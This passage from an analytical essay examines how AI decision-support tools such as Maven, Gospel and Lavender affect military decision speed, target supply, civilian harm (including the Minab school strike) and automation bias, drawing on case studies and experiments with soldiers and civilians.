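The result still has some value despite those conditions. Tired people in war also face unfamiliar problems, and software that retains every page of the briefing would help them. But the experiment doesn't show how experienced planners would compare with the software on a problem they know.

### Why the whole cycle speeds up less

Suppose a headquarters needs ten hours to reach a decision, six for analysis and four for human deliberation. Software that makes the analysis 100 times faster cuts the six hours to less than four minutes. The total falls to 4.06 hours, so the whole process is only about 2.5 times as fast.

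Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share f of the time goes on work that becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is 0.6 and s is 100. However large s becomes, the gain cannot exceed 1 / (1 − f), which is 2.5.

| Analysis (hours) | Deliberation (hours) | Total (hours) | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 10 | – |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | 2.2 times |
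| 0.06 | 4 | 4.06 | 2.5 times |
| 0.06 | 2 | 2.06 | 4.9 times |
| 0.06 | 1 | 1.06 | 9.4 times |
| 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 32 times |

Speeding up the analysis a hundredfold instead of tenfold saves only about another half an hour. Any large gain after that has to come from reducing the time people take.

This makes cutting deliberation more attractive to a commander in a hurry. Reducing it from four hours to two would have shortened the cycle by a fifth before the software was introduced, but shortens it by half afterwards. People deliberate for as long as before, but their deliberation now accounts for nearly all the delay. Pressure to deliberate less can therefore build within a single headquarters, whatever its rivals are doing.

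A senior targeting officer's estimate fits this pattern. According to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, the officer could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. That speedup of about 2.7 times is far below the gains officials report for analysis. Army leaders hope to reach a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target, according to Probasco. At 80 an hour, that would take 12 or 13 people working without a break, and adding people would not make each decision faster.

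Planning has other slow steps too. In the Air Force's model, writing courses of action is one of 13 steps. If all 13 took equally long, writing courses of action 19 times faster would shorten the whole process by about 7 per cent.

Fast software can also create work. In the July experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Reviewing one tool's output at one minute per solution would take more than 100 hours. A better-designed tool would show only the best few, but then the software would filter out the other plans before anyone saw them.

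The ten-hour example is simplified. Staff often start deliberating before the analysis is complete, and a clear map may help them decide faster. But the example also leaves out the hours an aircraft spends flying to its target, which better analysis does little to shorten.

### What the first day in Iran measured

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as Defense One (2026) reported from military fact sheets. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

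Other comparisons make the number seem less exceptional. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites experts who put it at roughly twice the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" assault on Iraq. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, notes that Israel claimed to have hit 1,600 Hezbollah targets in 24 hours in September 2024.

The number of targets struck in a day does not show when planners chose them. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the campaign the culmination of "months and in some cases years" of planning against this set of targets, as reported in IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. The first day's targets included headquarters, air defences and missile sites, many of which had probably been in the same place for a long time. Planners could have compiled much of the target list at an ordinary pace before the strikes began.

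The *Washington Post* described a faster process, in which its sources said Maven and Claude had suggested hundreds of targets and were turning "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*). Both accounts could be true if the fixed sites came from the old list and the software found ships and mobile launchers as they moved, but the published totals do not separate these two groups of targets.

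CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reports about 6,000 targets struck in the first 13 days of the campaign, and the White House reported more than 13,000 in the first 38. If the first day accounted for 1,000, US forces struck roughly 420 a day for the next 12 days and 280 a day after that. Rudaw reports that Maven could by then process 5,000 targets a day. If that is right, something other than analysis limited the campaign's pace, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions, the time needed for approval, or a shortage of targets worth hitting. The totals also don't measure whether the targets were the right ones, and one strike on the first day hit a primary school in Minab.

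RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the tempo of the first day as unachievable by humans alone. That may well be true of the sorting and matching behind it, but the first day is weak evidence of a faster decision cycle because so much of the list existed beforehand. Kahn and colleagues cite more relevant reports that Maven gets information to senior commanders in minutes, when it used to take hours or days. How long the commanders then spent on their decisions is not public.

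### Where speed wins and where it seldom does

In missile defence, even a perfect decision is worthless if it comes after the missile arrives. The planners of the Strategic Defense Initiative justified automation on these grounds, as Lindsay recalls in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. But speed is not enough by itself, as the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft showed.

Cyber defence is moving in the same direction. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* (2026) tracks how long attackers take to exploit a software flaw after it is disclosed. This time fell to a month in 2025 and below a week and then a day in 2026, and it is projected to reach one minute by 2028. Even if the projection is wrong, an organisation that repairs its systems once a month is already too late for the fastest attackers. According to The Cipher Brief, having AI raise alerts and people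 make the decisions is adequate for routine work, but would probably not be enough against a capable enemy.

In both missile and cyber defence, the attacker sets the deadline, the defender's goal is clear, and the right response is usually to block the attack. People can settle most of the rules in advance, which is when Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument allows for full automation.

Campaign planning seldom has such a deadline. A staff that drafts a plan in one minute may still need weeks to move the troops, fuel and ammunition. Faster planning helps if the enemy's line is collapsing and the opportunity will last a day, but it helps much less in deciding whether an attack is worth the risk of a wider war.

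Ending a war depends even less on a fast cycle, because the enemy has to accept terms and the government has to decide what it will settle for. Israel announced 1,600 targets on the first day of its campaign in Lebanon, and the ceasefire came two months later, after about 11,000 more targets. The war against Iran also went on for weeks after its first day. These cases count against the idea that a very fast opening settles a war, and they are consistent with Goldfarb and Lindsay's expectation that AI could make wars longer. They don't show that speed is useless, since either war might have lasted longer or gone worse with slower strikes.

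Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, an essay for the US National Defense University, disagrees and expects differences in the quality and speed of decisions to be decisive. The essay gives no example of a war decided in this way. The Air Force experiments don't provide one either, because the published results are scores for plans and don't show who would have won the battle. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, asked whether a faster loop is a useful aim against rivals with similar tools. If both sides become 2.5 times faster, neither gains a speed advantage over the other.

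### Whether competition removes the human steps

The argument from competition can persuade both sides to speed up even if neither gains in the end. Suppose two rival headquarters both have the 4.06-hour cycle. One cuts deliberation from four hours to one and now completes nearly four cycles for each of its rival's. The rival copies the change. They are now equally fast again, but each has only a quarter of its original time to think. Each side may cut deliberation because it fears being slower, even without proof that speed wins.

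CNAS applies this reasoning to drone swarms. A swarm overwhelms the defenders' ability to respond, so they hand more of the defence to machines. As both sides hand over more tasks, people can no longer supervise all the machines and have to trust them. Allen and Husain made a related appeal in 2017, warning that America's adversaries were already moving ahead. Klare (2021) observed in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* that the US commission's work had rested from the start on the idea of a struggle with rivals, presumably China and Russia.

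Plenty of evidence shows that competition speeds up adoption. In the January memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", which here means AI that does not fully do what its users intend. There is much less evidence that competition has removed human decisions from planning or targeting. The general who presented the July experiment said people would have to check the plans and make the decision "for the foreseeable future", and Ohlund described the tools as parts of a larger system, not replacements for planners.

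Officers have obvious reasons to say such things in public, and keeping a human step does not guarantee that people will have as much time for it. An officer might still decide on every target, but on 80 an hour instead of 30. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the need to act quickly could lead officers to delegate decisions to software even if they know it makes errors. Competition may therefore shorten the human steps long before anyone removes them.

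Lindsay is sceptical of war at machine speed, joking that it "is just 10 years away, and it always will be". The reasons are much the same as those Lindsay and Goldfarb gave for predicting larger staffs and enemies who adapt. Writing for Georgia Tech shortly after the war with Iran began, Lindsay credited the opening strikes to decades of investment and skilled staff as well as to AI. Lindsay added that seeing farther and hitting faster gives a headquarters much more information to process.

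The joke no longer applies to some kinds of analysis, since software can now draft an air plan in seconds. Lindsay's point applies better to the decision cycle as a whole, where the pace still depends in large part on people, aircraft and politics. But it does not resolve the worry about competition. Officers who believe they are in a race can cut short their own deliberation to pursue machine speed, even if no army ever reaches it.

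The competitive argument is most convincing where a slow defence would fail completely, such as against drone swarms and missiles. In campaign planning, a rival that skips deliberation may only make its mistakes sooner, and a government that recognised this would have little reason to copy it.

### Using the saved time to think

A headquarters could also use the time it saves to deliberate. If it kept its ten-hour cycle, it would have 9.94 hours to deliberate instead of four. If it shortened the cycle to seven hours, it would still have almost seven. Dennis Williams, a Canadian captain who took part in the September experiment, hoped for something like this. He told Henley that AI could free up time for "the human aspects of warfare".

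This is a good reply to the claim that faster analysis must displace thought, but only where the deadline leaves time to think. A missile-defence crew has to do its thinking beforehand, when it sets the rules. Campaign planners can often take the extra hours. In a crisis between states, leaders may have more time than they believe if fear of being struck first makes them hurry.

Annett proposes that people approve each decision that might escalate the war, and only supervise where tempo matters more. That seems sensible, but somebody has to notice in time which kind of decision it is.

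Whether planners get the extra hours also depends on what their superiors measure. Hegseth's memo requires monthly reports on how quickly the main AI projects deploy software and on their "operational cycle-time". It also calls for figures on usage and mission impact, but none on how long people had to consider a decision. Annett thinks speed will be decisive, but still wants armed forces to assess the quality of decisions and how well they control escalation. Without some such measure, an officer judged on cycle time gains nothing by using the six saved hours to think.

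## How a larger supply of targets can change strategy

A headquarters that saves six hours on analysis may use the time to find more targets. The additional targets can change the course of a war even if nobody in government decides to change it.

The number of targets a force strikes in a day can't exceed the lowest of three limits: the targets its staff have prepared and approved, the strikes its aircraft and munitions allow, and any ceiling its leaders have set. Suppose analysts can prepare 10 targets a day and the air force could strike 150. The campaign runs at 10 strikes a day, and ministers have no reason to discuss a ceiling. If software raises the supply to 200 targets a day, the campaign can grow to 150 strikes a day unless someone sets a ceiling. This can happen without anyone approving the larger campaign, even if each strike goes through the usual approval.

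When a slow staff could list only ten targets, officers had to argue about which mattered most, and somebody might have asked whether a bridge near a neutral neighbour was worth including. A list of 200 can include the bridge without that argument. A government that wanted to push the enemy into talks could then find that its forces had already destroyed most of what it might have threatened. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining in war, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the power to hurt is most useful while a state holds it in reserve.

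A longer target list can also make a campaign more restrained. Planners with 200 options can drop the doubtful ones and choose a depot with no houses around it, whereas planners with ten may strike whatever is on the list. The effect depends largely on how commanders measure progress, and a targeting headquarters can most easily measure its own output.

### The body count in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam had no front line whose movement would show who was winning. General William Westmoreland, who led US forces there until 1968, pursued attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. Staffs therefore counted bodies, and superiors judged units partly by their counts.

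US body counts in Vietnam were unreliable. During Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, from December 1968 to May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters but captured only 748 weapons. An internal Army inquiry later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 civilians might have died. For *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam, and 61 per cent of those who replied said that units often inflated the body count.

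Even an honest count of enemy dead would have been misleading, because North Vietnam accepted very heavy losses and could often limit them by choosing when to fight. Officers could report a rising number every month without anyone establishing that attrition was working. Decision-support software makes such figures much easier to produce, and a count of targets struck is an even weaker measure than a count of dead soldiers, because it records the attacker's strikes rather than the enemy's losses.

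By July 2026, US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran. According to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had by then told Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few tankers were risking passage through the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

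This is an outsider's interpretation, because the leaders' reasoning isn't public, and they may simply have misjudged how much Iran would endure. US generals also complained of running out of targets in Korea, long before AI. But when a target list runs out, a government can ask whether the strikes are achieving anything, or its headquarters can refill the list by accepting less important targets. Officers have a reason to refill it if they report progress as the number of strikes.

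### Lawful targets and restraint

Even a perfectly accurate list of lawful targets could lead to far more destruction. Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, two Israeli law scholars, have developed this argument, and *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises it. The law of armed conflict prohibits some attacks, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, but it never obliges an army to strike every lawful target. Armies have held back for moral or practical reasons, and because they could not find and attack all of these targets.

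Software weakens that last restraint. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. The system would match the staff's annual output in two days and produce 18,250 targets in a year. The army can then come much closer to doing all that the law allows.

The rule of proportionality does little to stop total civilian deaths from rising with the number of strikes. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and commanders apply it one attack at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that every strike is lawful and kills two civilians on average. A hundred strikes would kill 200 civilians and 18,250 would kill 36,500, even though commanders followed the rule each time.

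Shereshevsky and Shany consider making the rule stricter for strikes that rely on decision-support software. One version would presume a strike unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. The threshold would limit the harm from each strike but not the number of strikes. If it halved the average harm to one death per strike, 18,250 strikes would still kill 18,250 people. Allowing only high-value targets would limit the number directly, but a commander under pressure could define "high-value" loosely.

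Shereshevsky acknowledges that both versions could also encourage the defending side to place more of its soldiers among civilians. The stricter rule would also apply only to software-assisted strikes, so an army could avoid the rule by having an analyst re-enter the software's suggestions as ordinary intelligence, or by not using software that would have distinguished a clinic from a barracks.

Shereshevsky says that the argument about restraint rests on theoretical analysis, not empirical findings, and leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy less without the software. The argument explains how destruction could grow without a single unlawful strike, but evidence from actual wars is needed to show whether it has grown in this way.

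### How long reviewers have per target

The supply of targets also affects how carefully people can check each one. In a hypothetical headquarters, 20 reviewers who each work twelve hours a day have 240 hours between them. If they have to review 1,000 targets in a day, they have an average of 14.4 minutes for each.

| Targets per day | Reviewer time per target |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4 hours 48 minutes |
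| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes |

These averages assume no breaks and only one reviewer per target. If two people must check each target independently, the average time for each check falls from 14.4 minutes to 7.2. To spend half an hour on each of the 1,000 targets, the headquarters would need about 42 reviewers.

Sensible reviewers would not divide their time equally. If they spent an hour on each of the 200 hardest cases, they would have three minutes left for each of the other 800. This works well as long as they can tell which cases are hard. A building that a database has listed as a naval facility for years may look easy even if the listing is wrong.

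Whether 14 minutes is enough for a review depends largely on the work done beforehand, as with the list approved at twenty seconds a name, but it is too short to request a new satellite image, wait for it and compare it with an old one. The calculation shows what extra people or earlier work a commander would need to keep the same standard with a longer list, but it can't establish that a force reviewed its targets badly.

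### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, reports that Israel's Gospel system generated up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts used to identify about 50 a year. That is a 730-fold increase if taken literally, but wartime capacity before Gospel must have been higher than 50 a year, because Israeli forces struck between 5,000 and 6,000 targets in the 51-day Gaza war of 2014, according to a December 2023 report in *The Guardian*. The same report put the total for the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023 at 15,000. The rate of strikes therefore rose roughly fourfold, from about 110 a day to about 430.

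In their April 2024 report on Lavender, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* wrote that early in the war the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One unnamed source described spending 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The sources said their own check of a sample had found the system wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

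The hypothetical team of 20 reviewers could review all 37,000 names in a little over ten hours at 20 seconds a name, but would need 37 days at 14.4 minutes a name. An army can use a list that long at short notice only if its reviews are very brief or it has far more reviewers.

What the reviewer checks also matters. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the process into deciding which kinds of people the law allows an army to attack, deciding whether a particular person is one of them, and finding that person. Confirming that a target is male does almost nothing to settle the second step, where the software's mistakes would arise.

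The Israeli military denied the account. It said that Lavender was only a database to aid human analysts, not a list of operatives whom forces could attack, and that the army did not use AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist. An article in *JUSTICE* (2026), a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, describes a "Target Room" in which legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets before a commander decides. The article, which is sympathetic to the army, accepts that critics can see such rapid suggestions as falling short of the duty to take all feasible precautions, but argues that the army's standing procedures answer that criticism.

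The two accounts overlap more than they appear to. A database becomes a target list when commanders decide to attack the people it scores highly, and a 20-second check of a name can formally count as an examination. Logs of how long reviewers spent on each name and how many names they rejected would settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published them.

Later reporting put more weight on the rules than on the software. In December 2024 the *New York Times* described an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, including strikes on fighters and sites that had not previously been priorities. Lavender could score a junior fighter without that order, but the order made the score much more likely to lead to an attack on a family home. According to *+972*, officers received general approval to use Lavender's lists about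 two weeks after the order.

A defence of the army against this reporting, published in The Cipher Brief, argues that the legal test is whether a commander's judgement was reasonable in the circumstances, that no manual fixes an acceptable number of civilian deaths, and that an enemy's military value varies greatly with their role. This is a fair description of the law. But if value depends on role, a general allowance of up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter is hard to justify, because junior fighters usually have the least military value.

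### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike, and that outdated targeting data might have caused it.

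The building had once been part of a naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, explains why it was still labelled that way. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the official database that staff use to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

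Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. A reviewer had to compare new images with old ones to see why they mattered. Without that comparison, there was little reason to doubt the outdated entry.

People had other chances to catch the mistake. US doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, in which staff check whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN in July that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were part of the Pentagon's own target-development platform. This is compatible with the story of the missing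 note, since the platform could flag an entry as old without recording that the building was now a school.

There is much less public evidence about AI's role. Former officials told Semafor that people were to blame because they had given Maven outdated data. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) mentions a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. Both accounts could be true if Maven took the site from the official database, repeating an error that people had left there for years. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the reported causes, alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

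The Pentagon's findings might clarify this. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the department intended to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. They were still unpublished three weeks after the elections.

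No public evidence so far establishes that AI caused the error, and similar mistakes predate Project Maven. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians after forces misidentified them. The 2015 strike came two years before Project Maven began.

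A shortage of time on the day doesn't explain the strike well either. The school was a fixed site, and according to General Caine, planners had months or years to prepare. If staff had 5,000 old entries to re-verify at two hours each, the hypothetical team of 20 would finish in about 42 days. Commanders could have ordered that review before the war.

The more plausible link with a large supply of targets is indirect: re-verifying a long list is a major project that needs staff and causes delays somebody has to accept. Jack Shanahan, the general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians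 shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025. Nobody has shown that a larger centre would have caught this particular mistake, but the department was cutting these staff while it expanded software that could propose more strikes.

More software could also have helped. Some targeting experts want automated comparisons with public maps, which could flag a target listed as a naval base that the maps now show as a school. But such flags can be ignored, as the alerts were, so they protect people only if an officer has to resolve them before the strike can go ahead.

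Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Minab supports that concern better than it supports the warning that targeting may move too fast for humans to authenticate. A person can approve a target that nobody has authenticated, but the staff at Minab seem to have had time to authenticate theirs and not used it.

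### Whether the software or the rules drive destruction

A rival explanation is that governments destroy as much as their aims and rules allow, and that software is only a tool for doing so. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* supports part of this explanation. Israeli military lawyers must approve every target, whether a person or a machine proposed it, even when there are hundreds in a day. RUSI concludes that strikes that kill so many civilians are deliberate decisions, made with extensive knowledge of the likely casualties. On this view, blaming the software excuses the people who chose the rules. GRIP more cautiously says that the destruction in Gaza might have been the same without AI.

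At the start of the war in Gaza, the sequence of events favours the rival explanation, because the permissive order came before the general use of Lavender. But the same *New York Times* investigation reported that the army used up much of its pre-war database of vetted targets within days, then relied on AI on a very large scale to find new ones. Permissive rules can't produce strikes if the staff runs out of targets. If an army's lawyers require a documented military purpose for each attack, a system that produces this documentation quickly may allow a permissive policy to continue.

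A hypothetical example shows why the effects of the software and the rules on strikes are hard to separate. Suppose a staff proposes 50 possible targets a day without software and 1,000 with it. Strict rules allow strikes on 10 per cent of them and permissive rules on 60 per cent, and the army has enough aircraft to carry out every permitted strike.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
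| **Strict rules** | 5 strikes a day | 100 strikes a day |
| **Permissive rules** | 30 strikes a day | 600 strikes a day |

If software multiplies an army's strikes by 20 and more permissive rules multiply them by 6, adopting both at once raises the number from 5 to 600. An outsider who sees only the total increase cannot tell which change caused most of it. Comparing Gaza in 2014 with Gaza in 2023 raises the same problem, because the software was new, the rules were looser, and after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 the Israeli government had also changed its aim to destroying Hamas.

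The informative cases are those in which only the rules or only the software changes. Vietnam comes close to a case of permissive rules without software, and Operation Speedy Express shows how much killing such rules can produce. Gaza may be a partial example of the opposite. According to the *New York Times*, from November 2023 the Israeli army halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger in some strikes on low-ranking fighters, while its software remained in use. A fall in strikes after that date could not be attributed to the rules alone, because the army was also saving ammunition by then.

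Before-and-after comparisons for Maven are also hard to interpret. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That finding seriously challenges officials' claims that it did. It does not establish that Maven caused the additional deaths, because the location and intensity of the fighting can change in the same months as the software.

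A better comparison would follow similar units in the same war, under the same orders, that received the software at different times. If the supply of targets drives destruction, the units that got the software first should have begun to strike more while the others did not. If rules and aims are responsible, the early units should have changed little when they got it, and all the units should have changed together when their orders did. Days when the system failed would provide a second test. For each day, researchers would need the number of targets proposed, approved and rejected, the minutes spent on review, the rules in force, the aircraft available and the civilian harm that followed.

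Armed forces already have most of this information, except perhaps the last item. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess the effects of AI-assisted operations can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse. The public evidence from Gaza suggests that rules and aims explain the first surge of strikes better than software does. The software's contribution is easier to see after the first few days, when a human staff would have run short of targets and someone would have had to decide whether to continue.

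## Whether soldiers defer to the machine

A person must approve each strike, however long the target list. This protects people only if reviewers notice when the software is wrong, and many writers on military AI assume they won't. Shereshevsky objects that writers have repeated this assumption so often that it could become conventional wisdom without evidence. A few experiments now provide some evidence, and most of it doesn't fit the assumption.

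Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to errors of commission, where people act on wrong output, for example by shelling a bus because the map labels it a military truck. It can also lead to errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, for example by overlooking a launcher the detector did not flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's output even though it is at least as reliable as the alternative.

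Both definitions depend on how accurate the machine is, so an observer can't diagnose either fault from behaviour alone. Suppose an analyst and a program each decide whether a vehicle is a bus or a truck, make their mistakes independently, and disagree. If the analyst is right with probability q and the program with probability r, the chance that the program is right this time is:

r(1 − q) / (r(1 − q) + q(1 − r))

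The program is right in more than half of disagreements whenever its accuracy, r, is higher than the analyst's, q. An analyst who is right 80 per cent of the time should defer to a program that is right 90 per cent of the time, because the program will be right in 69 per cent of their disagreements. The analyst should ignore a program that is right only 60 per cent of the time, because it will be right in just 27 per cent of them. An analyst who always defers is therefore sensible with the better program but biased with the worse one. The consequences of each kind of error also matter. An officer who would rather miss ten trucks than hit one bus can reject good advice without being averse to algorithms.

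### The Patriot and the Vincennes

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery detected a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed they were the target. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

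Acting on a wrong classification is an error of commission, but the crew's psychology explains only part of it. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss, published in 2004, found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which made it harder to check with anyone else. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, set off by an error in an automated aid and made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings. A crew can therefore rely too much on a machine just by following its training and procedures.

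The usual example of algorithm aversion is the USS Vincennes, a cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

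The US Navy's 1988 investigation found that Aegis had recorded a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported a descending one and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. On this account, the system supplied correct data and the crew misidentified the aircraft. Critics of the ship's design add that the large screens did not show altitude, so a sailor had to compare readings on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. P. W. Singer draws the opposite lesson in *Wired for War* (2009), writing that the system displayed the airliner with a symbol that made it look like an F-14, and that the crew trusted the symbol over the data.

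Writers have used the same accident as an example of both trusting a computer too much and trusting it too little. The investigation's account fits neither very well. It describes people misreading a correct number during a gunfight, with less than four minutes to decide, which is different from distrusting the computer. Accidents show what can go wrong, but we can rarely tell from them what the people involved believed about the machine.

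*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then rules. Accidents involving these systems are therefore a limited guide to how crews will treat learned models, whose weaknesses no manual can fully list.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn used a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to test how people respond to advice. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden.

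After answering, participants usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training. They also randomized whether the advice was correct, so it was right only about half the time, however they described the adviser.

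Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. The well-tested human was the most persuasive adviser. When advisers were still in training, participants preferred the algorithm to the human. They also changed their answers about three and a half percentage points more often when the aircraft was harder to see.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answer on an algorithm's advice. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, 25 per cent for those with somewhat higher scores, and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they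 understand it.

The curve is plausible, but it measures switching, which is not the same as bias. Someone who changes a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. Most participants also had little reason to trust their own answers, since they got 53 per cent of the practice pictures right, barely better than chance. It was therefore reasonable to take the advice of an algorithm described as extensively tested, even though the description was misleading.

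### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those rounds include ones in which the advice was right and so could not have led anyone into error. The paper also gives figures of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, which are higher mainly because they count only rounds in which the advice was wrong. These figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores,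 and background in and attitudes to AI, but the raw counts give almost the same result, as the table shows.

| Rounds included | Cadets who switched to a wrong answer | Civilians who switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Only rounds with wrong advice (about half) | 20 of about 258 (7.8%) | 143 of about 796 (18.0%) |
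| Only rounds with wrong advice after a right first answer (estimated) | 20 of about 199 (10%) | 143 of about 414 (35%) |

The last row is an estimate based on practice scores. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right and civilians 52 per cent. The estimate covers only rounds in which a person's first answer was right, because only then could they switch from a right answer to a wrong one. If people did about as well in the easier test rounds as in practice, wrong advice changed a right answer about one time in ten for cadets and one time in three for civilians.

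The figures for algorithm aversion are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. They conclude that both groups were far more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, and that the cadets' training had not reduced this reluctance. They say they analysed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which would have removed about half of the rounds with advice. But the 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and should have received AI advice in four-ninths of them, or about 524. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to have left out almost none.

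The study counts advice as followed only when someone changes an answer to match it. Rounds in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed from the start therefore almost certainly counted as aversion. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly" and kept that answer after the algorithm gave the same one would count as having rejected correct advice. Because about half of all advice was correct, any group that seldom changes its answers will score just under 50 per cent for aversion, however much it trusts the algorithm.

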